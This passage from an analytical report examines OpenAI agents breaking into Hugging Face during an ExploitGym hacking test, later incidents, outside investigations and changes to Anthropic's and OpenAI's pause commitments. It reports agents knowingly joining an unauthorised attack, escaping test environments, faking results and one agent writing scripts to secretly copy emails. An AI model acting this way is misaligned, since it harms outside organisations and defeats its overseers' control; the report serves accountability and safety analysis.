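Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in anyway. They believed the research would help the others, and they were generally inclined to help.

The number of agents matters too. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in the July tests. Suppose there were 20,000, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is 86 per cent (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰), and with a message board, one success is enough for all of them. (Agents running on the same model aren't really independent, so the true figure could be quite different.)

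Finally, there was pressure to move quickly. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California's attorney general calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is the production pressure that Barkett and colleagues describe. However, Bonta is suing OpenAI, and no court has tested his claim. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. The research model wasn't due for release, so a deadline to launch it can't explain their advice, but a company in a hurry may still give its staff too little time to investigate alerts.

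These forces made some breach likely, but several depended on choices that OpenAI could have made differently, such as which tasks to include. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing all 198 would probably have meant much less discussion on the board. But some may be very difficult rather than impossible, and a test without its hardest tasks reveals less about the strongest models.

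OpenAI could also have given the agents different instructions. In experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction applied to the 20,000 agents in the example, the chance of an escape would fall from 86 per cent to about 2 per cent. This result deserves some caution, because OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests.

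So the answer depends on what OpenAI would have done during the stop. If it had only made the repairs it made in July, stopping in June would most likely have done little more than delay the breach. If it had kept the tests off until it could isolate the agents as it did on 20 July, it would probably have prevented this breach. The staff on call in June were unlikely to demand that much after one alert, but the leaders who approved the restart could have demanded it.

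It is much harder to argue that OpenAI would have avoided every breach that summer. The company was training several models to be persistent, and some of them had already misused outside accounts. Preventing all such incidents would have required the company to change how it ran its research, which no single person on call could have done.

### What outsiders could investigate

The people who decided not to stop the run on 27 June have never publicly explained their decision, and the outside investigators didn't ask them to. OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions with METR and Redwood Research, all about the models, the test and the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues took nearly all their data from 7 July onwards.

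Their remit did not cover the incidents during training in May or the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also did not cover how effective the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its plans to fix the problems were. The advice of 27 June was not covered by the agreed questions, although it fell within the agreed dates, so the public account of who knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

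The investigation was still valuable. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work, though most seemed to have small gaps. OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published, but the investigators could say if it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They reported no such removals beyond those marked in the text.

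They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do much of the analysis. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. They didn't catch it lying, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models involved. That access would help explain why agents behave as they do. To find out why people let them carry on, investigators would also need internal messages and interviews, like those the House committee obtained from Boeing.

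California has subpoenaed OpenAI for documents. According to The Vanguard USA, the state's complaint says OpenAI mostly sent public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

In November OpenAI announced that four organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful work.

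Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Under the current terms, though, an assessor might know that an alert went off without learning who decided to ignore it.

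### How many separate failures?

The Hugging Face break-in was the first of many incidents that OpenAI disclosed. In September OpenAI published six more under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Later that month it revealed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

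In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. California says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had made 27 of these cases public by the time of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

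These numbers don't measure how quickly the problem is growing. After July, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs, so it was bound to find old incidents that nobody had noticed. They also aren't 80 independent pieces of evidence that such failures are inevitable. Many of the agents shared the same training methods, network and staff, so their failures may largely have a common cause.

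Incidents at other companies, such as the break-ins by Anthropic's models, are more informative. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents involving major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Vanguard USA quoted an OpenAI spokesperson describing the problem as one that "every major AI lab" has identified.

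Even these cases aren't fully independent, since developers build similar systems and can use the same outside tests or testing contractors. If a contractor wrongly connects a test to the internet, that one mistake can cause breaches at several companies in the same month.

Together, the incidents are fairly good evidence that persistent agents will often break rules to finish a task, whoever built them. They provide much less evidence about institutions. To assess institutions, investigators would need to know when each company first received a warning, who could have stopped the agents, and how long that person took to act. They would also need examples of staff who stopped a run after the first alert, but companies have little reason to publicise a test that ended early without harm.

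In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report to the General Assembly. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the panel treats loss of control as a practical threshold, at which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents partly met that description, because the company failed to constrain them. But responders stopped the ExploitGym runs once they decided to, and had blocked new ones by the next day.

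The panel's definition is about technical control, so it can miss an institutional failure. After the June alert, staff could probably have stopped the run, but it continued for another week. Panel member Qinghua Lu wants safeguards that cover the AI and "the system around it". At OpenAI, that system would have to include the on-call staff and whoever reads their advice.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a case that ended much better. During a training run on 17 October, an agent was writing a document about health and fitness priorities. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the agent's record of its work had grown too long, so a summary replaced it. The summary was accurate, but the agent began an unrelated task and wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised address. It never ran them, and OpenAI's automated monitoring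 found them.

OpenAI suspects that this behaviour came from training intended to help models resist prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. If so, a safety measure created a new way for the system to fail, as Perrow would have predicted, and another caught the failure.

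## Promises to pause AI development, and what became of them

Stopping a single hacking test, as OpenAI did once it knew about Hugging Face, is a very small sacrifice for a company. The claim that competition makes a loss of control inevitable is about bigger pauses. If it is right, no frontier developer could hold back its most important work at a real sacrifice to itself, and developers would drop any promise to do so once keeping it looked damaging to them. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, but both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work later that year.

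### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training, delay the release, or both if it became able to build a more capable model before it could meet the policy's requirements for that model. The policy set these requirements by safety level, in a system loosely modelled on the American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below.

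Anthropic would test its models every three months, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, to detect when they were approaching the next level. Effective compute measures the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic aimed to set the warning line a factor of six below the level that worried it, so that a model just under the line at one test could grow fourfold before the next without reaching that level.

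If a model crossed the line before the protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training it and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already reached the next level, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior staff would consider deleting them.

Under the policy, Anthropic would also manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It stated in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. Anthropic did imagine loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development, but only after consulting governments.

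Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That month Anthropic also put the policy's third-level protections into effect, at what it considered a reasonable cost. Nobody had yet seen what the company would do if it couldn't meet the next level's requirements.

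### The new condition

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay its work in only two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its own safety, Anthropic will also delay until it does at least as well.

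This leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A promise to pause would matter most in such a race, because a leader with a rival just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, as Armstrong and colleagues showed with their race model. Anthropic would also lose the most by pausing then. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this adds little because a company can always consider pausing.

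Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and having outside experts review some of these reports. It may justify going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that rivals already create. If that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that the board consults about the policy. This requirement makes the argument harder to use, but in 2023 Anthropic had rejected it entirely.

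### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The second reason was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that the higher levels might require protections that no company can provide alone. Anthropic cited RAND's view that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

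These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one developer pauses while others go on without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models, which could leave the world less safe. The company was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, citing "heightened competition".

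Competition is the most important part of this explanation, because without rivals, the ambiguous tests and the difficulty of the higher levels would both have been reasons to wait. Anthropic had previously treated ambiguous tests as a reason for more caution, adding safeguards when it wasn't sure a model needed them. The promise to pause existed for exactly the case in which Anthropic couldn't meet the higher levels' requirements.

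The argument about rivals is serious, but it depends on how rivals would respond to a pause and how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier. Outsiders cannot easily check either, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in the answers.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why anybody else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

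Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change. He argued that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But the emergency exception in the 2023 text was much narrower than that, and its footnote about rivals suggested the opposite. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

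The LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that events had proved him right to call the policy empty. A reader asked where he had called it empty beforehand.

The old policy may have been about to impose demanding requirements. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. A company that must meet demanding requirements after crossing a threshold has a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed it, so keeping the old policy could have made these judgements less trustworthy.

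Still, the promise had not yet put Anthropic at a disadvantage to any rival. The company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose such changes, and the board approves them, so identifiable people made this decision before circumstances forced them to. They could have kept the promise until it required them to pause development of a model, though it is much less certain whether they would have kept it after that.

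### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

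The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and "more protective" is a weak limit if the rival has hardly any protection. If three developers with such a clause scored 8, 7 and 3 out of 10 for their safeguards, the first two could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third, so the least careful company would set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk is the main protection against this, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

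The clause does at least require a rival to do something first. Anthropic's new policy goes further, because the promise to delay lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if every rival has behaved well so far. (If they could all prove it, the other condition would apply.)

The same revision strengthened OpenAI's framework in another way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an assessment published at the time, praises it for covering the risk that a misaligned model causes harm while OpenAI is using it internally. But the assessment calls the planned safeguards against this risk inadequate, and criticizes the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

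### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its model training because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because it had determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. It restarted that run on 28 August.

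In September OpenAI halted training again and shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also halted some evaluations and training environments that year. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had got into the live systems of real organisations.

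These stops contradict the strongest version of the competitive argument, that a developer can never risk waiting. They are consistent with a weaker version, that a developer can stop only for as long as it doesn't lose its place. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival keeps working at the same speed. A two-week pause uses up about 15 per cent of that lead, whereas a six-month pause puts the company three months behind. The events of August therefore show that OpenAI could withstand a short pause, but they are little evidence of whether it could withstand the kind of open-ended pause that Anthropic promised in 2023.

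It's also unclear how far these pauses went against the companies' interests. Another break-in could have brought more lawsuits, frightened customers and given governments a reason to step in, so a company that cared only about money might have paused in August too. Commercial pressure can therefore sometimes favour caution, which is encouraging, but it would do so mainly after an embarrassing public failure. The staff on call in June faced no such pressure when they advised letting the test continue.

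OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company had already paid to develop the model and gave up whatever it would have earned from releasing it on time. No team in the Intelligence Rising wargames made a similar choice, but the players, unlike OpenAI, didn't have to face the consequences of what they released. OpenAI will have lost a few weeks of sales if it soon releases a slightly safer successor, but far more if rivals take its customers in the meantime.

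Anthropic has mostly moved from promising pauses in advance to deciding on them when the time comes. When a company promises in advance, rivals, staff and governments know what to expect, and whoever has to stop a model doesn't have to win the argument from scratch. A pause decided at the time may be just as effective, but only if the people then in charge want it.

### Learning or drift?

Barkett and colleagues suggest using the history of these policies as a partial test of whether developers are learning or drifting. If developers are learning, changes would follow new information about safety, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities would become more precise or stricter. If they are drifting, changes would follow competitive events, the language would become more permissive, and clauses about competitors would become entrenched.

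The table applies it to the main changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. The triggers are mostly those the companies gave, and the direction is a judgement about whether each change requires more or less of the company.

| Date | Company | Change | Apparent trigger | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests every six months instead of three, with no fixed safety margin | Experience of testing | Looser |
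| October 2024 | Anthropic | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Safety concern | Stricter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for helping states develop weapons | Safety concern | Stricter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | No promise to define each level's tests in advance | Complexity | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system | Competition | Looser |
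| April 2025 | OpenAI | Framework covers misaligned models in internal use | Safety concern | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | New analysis of threats | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to pause depends on rivals | Competition, politics and ambiguous tests | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, some with outside review | Experience of an earlier report | Stricter |
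| April 2026 | Anthropic | Trust must approve the outside reviewers | None given | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Fewer employees see unredacted risk reports | Secrecy and company growth | Looser |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Tighter isolation and permissions for research systems | Break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Stricter |

Six of the 12 changes in this table are looser and six are stricter. Both changes with a clear competitive trigger are looser, as drift predicts, but if the trigger had no bearing on the direction, both would still be looser by chance about 23 per cent of the time (6/12 × 5/11). The response to the clearest new safety information, in August 2026, was stricter, as learning predicts.

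Counting the rows also treats the changes as equally important, and they aren't. Making the promise to pause depend on rivals probably matters more than several of the stricter changes combined, because those mostly produce information, while the promise was meant to stop development.

The stated reasons for these changes are another weakness. In October 2024, Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its staff to rush, but it had also just finished a round of tests three days late. In May 2025, it excluded more insiders from the attackers its security standard had to protect against, arguing that the threats in question didn't require that protection. It put the standard into effect for the first time that same month. Both explanations are plausible, but a company would give them whether it had learned something or was lowering a standard it had trouble meeting.

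Looking at dates instead of explanations doesn't settle whether policies follow competitors, because competitive events are so frequent. If rivals release important models at random, at an average of 1.5 a month, there is a 78 per cent chance (1 − e^(−1.5)) that at least one came out in the month before any given policy change, even if the change had nothing to do with it. To show a connection, an analyst would have to find releases in the month before well over 78 per cent of policy changes.

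Competition can also make policies stricter. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, as Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. These policies were not drift, even though they followed a rival's action. Learning can also justify a looser rule, if experience shows that a precaution was useless. Drift is therefore easier to identify by considering both what prompted a change and whether it loosened or tightened the policy. The strongest sign of drift is a looser policy that follows a competitive event.

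By that standard, the table contains two strong signs of drift, one involving the most important promise either company had made, but it doesn't show that the companies are drifting in general. A fairer test would use every developer's revisions and ask people to judge the direction of each change without knowing its date or the company's explanation. The framework that OpenAI began rewriting in August would be a good place to start, because the company announced the rewrite after a safety failure. If the new version requires less of OpenAI than the old one did, it will be hard to attribute the change to learning.

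### Slowing down together

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei argued that the industry had to act together to slow the rate at which it improves its most capable models. He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination across the industry and then between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and promised evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees.

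Rosenbacke and colleagues record the replies. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details still needed work. Others in the industry wanted each company to get its own engineering right instead of slowing down.

Some of the people doing the work were more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned days earlier and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads a team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

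Amodei's essay uses the same reasoning as version 3.0 of his company's policy. In February, Anthropic withdrew a promise because no company can slow the others, and in September Amodei gave the same reason for asking everyone to make one. The two positions are consistent, and a company that sincerely believed the February argument should want the September one to succeed. But a company that wanted to look responsible without giving anything up could also ask for a slowdown it expected never to happen. Amodei thinks stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely, and that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

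To stand out, either company would have to make a sacrifice without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Admitting evaluators carries some risk, since they might find and publish something embarrassing. It also gives outsiders information they didn't have before, which is a real change. But it doesn't let them stop anything, and its value depends heavily on the terms of access. The assessors OpenAI admitted in November seem to have far less access than its employees do.

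The US government could have removed the problem Amodei described, at least among American companies, by making them all slow down at once, but it refused. The White House accord announced that month is voluntary, so a company that abandons it can expect bad publicity but no legal penalty. Each company therefore faces much the same choice as before. The United States and China also agreed to a dialogue about AI, which might eventually lead to something stronger. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987. Inspections would let each country check whether its rival is cheating, but the dialogue would first have to produce an agreement with something to inspect.

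Meanwhile, pausing was becoming more expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026, and report that it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Spread evenly over ten years, that sum would come to about $1 billion a week. Some of the computing power would stay in use during a pause in training, because customers would still be using the models Anthropic has already released. In 2023 the company had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop, but that promise isn't among the governance commitments in version 3.0.

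So the September statements changed very little of the structure, with the partial exception of the evaluators, who could matter more than they seem to. Anthropic has promised in its policy to delay if it has strong evidence that all of its competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic can't yet make one as good. Evaluators inside those companies could supply that evidence and so trigger a promise that would otherwise have no effect.

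The condition is hard to meet because it applies to all competitors with such models. If there were five, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of letting evaluators in and satisfying them, the condition would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). A single company in the United States or China that did not admit evaluators would release Anthropic from the promise. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' account of that September, only Amodei and Altman had committed their companies to admitting them.
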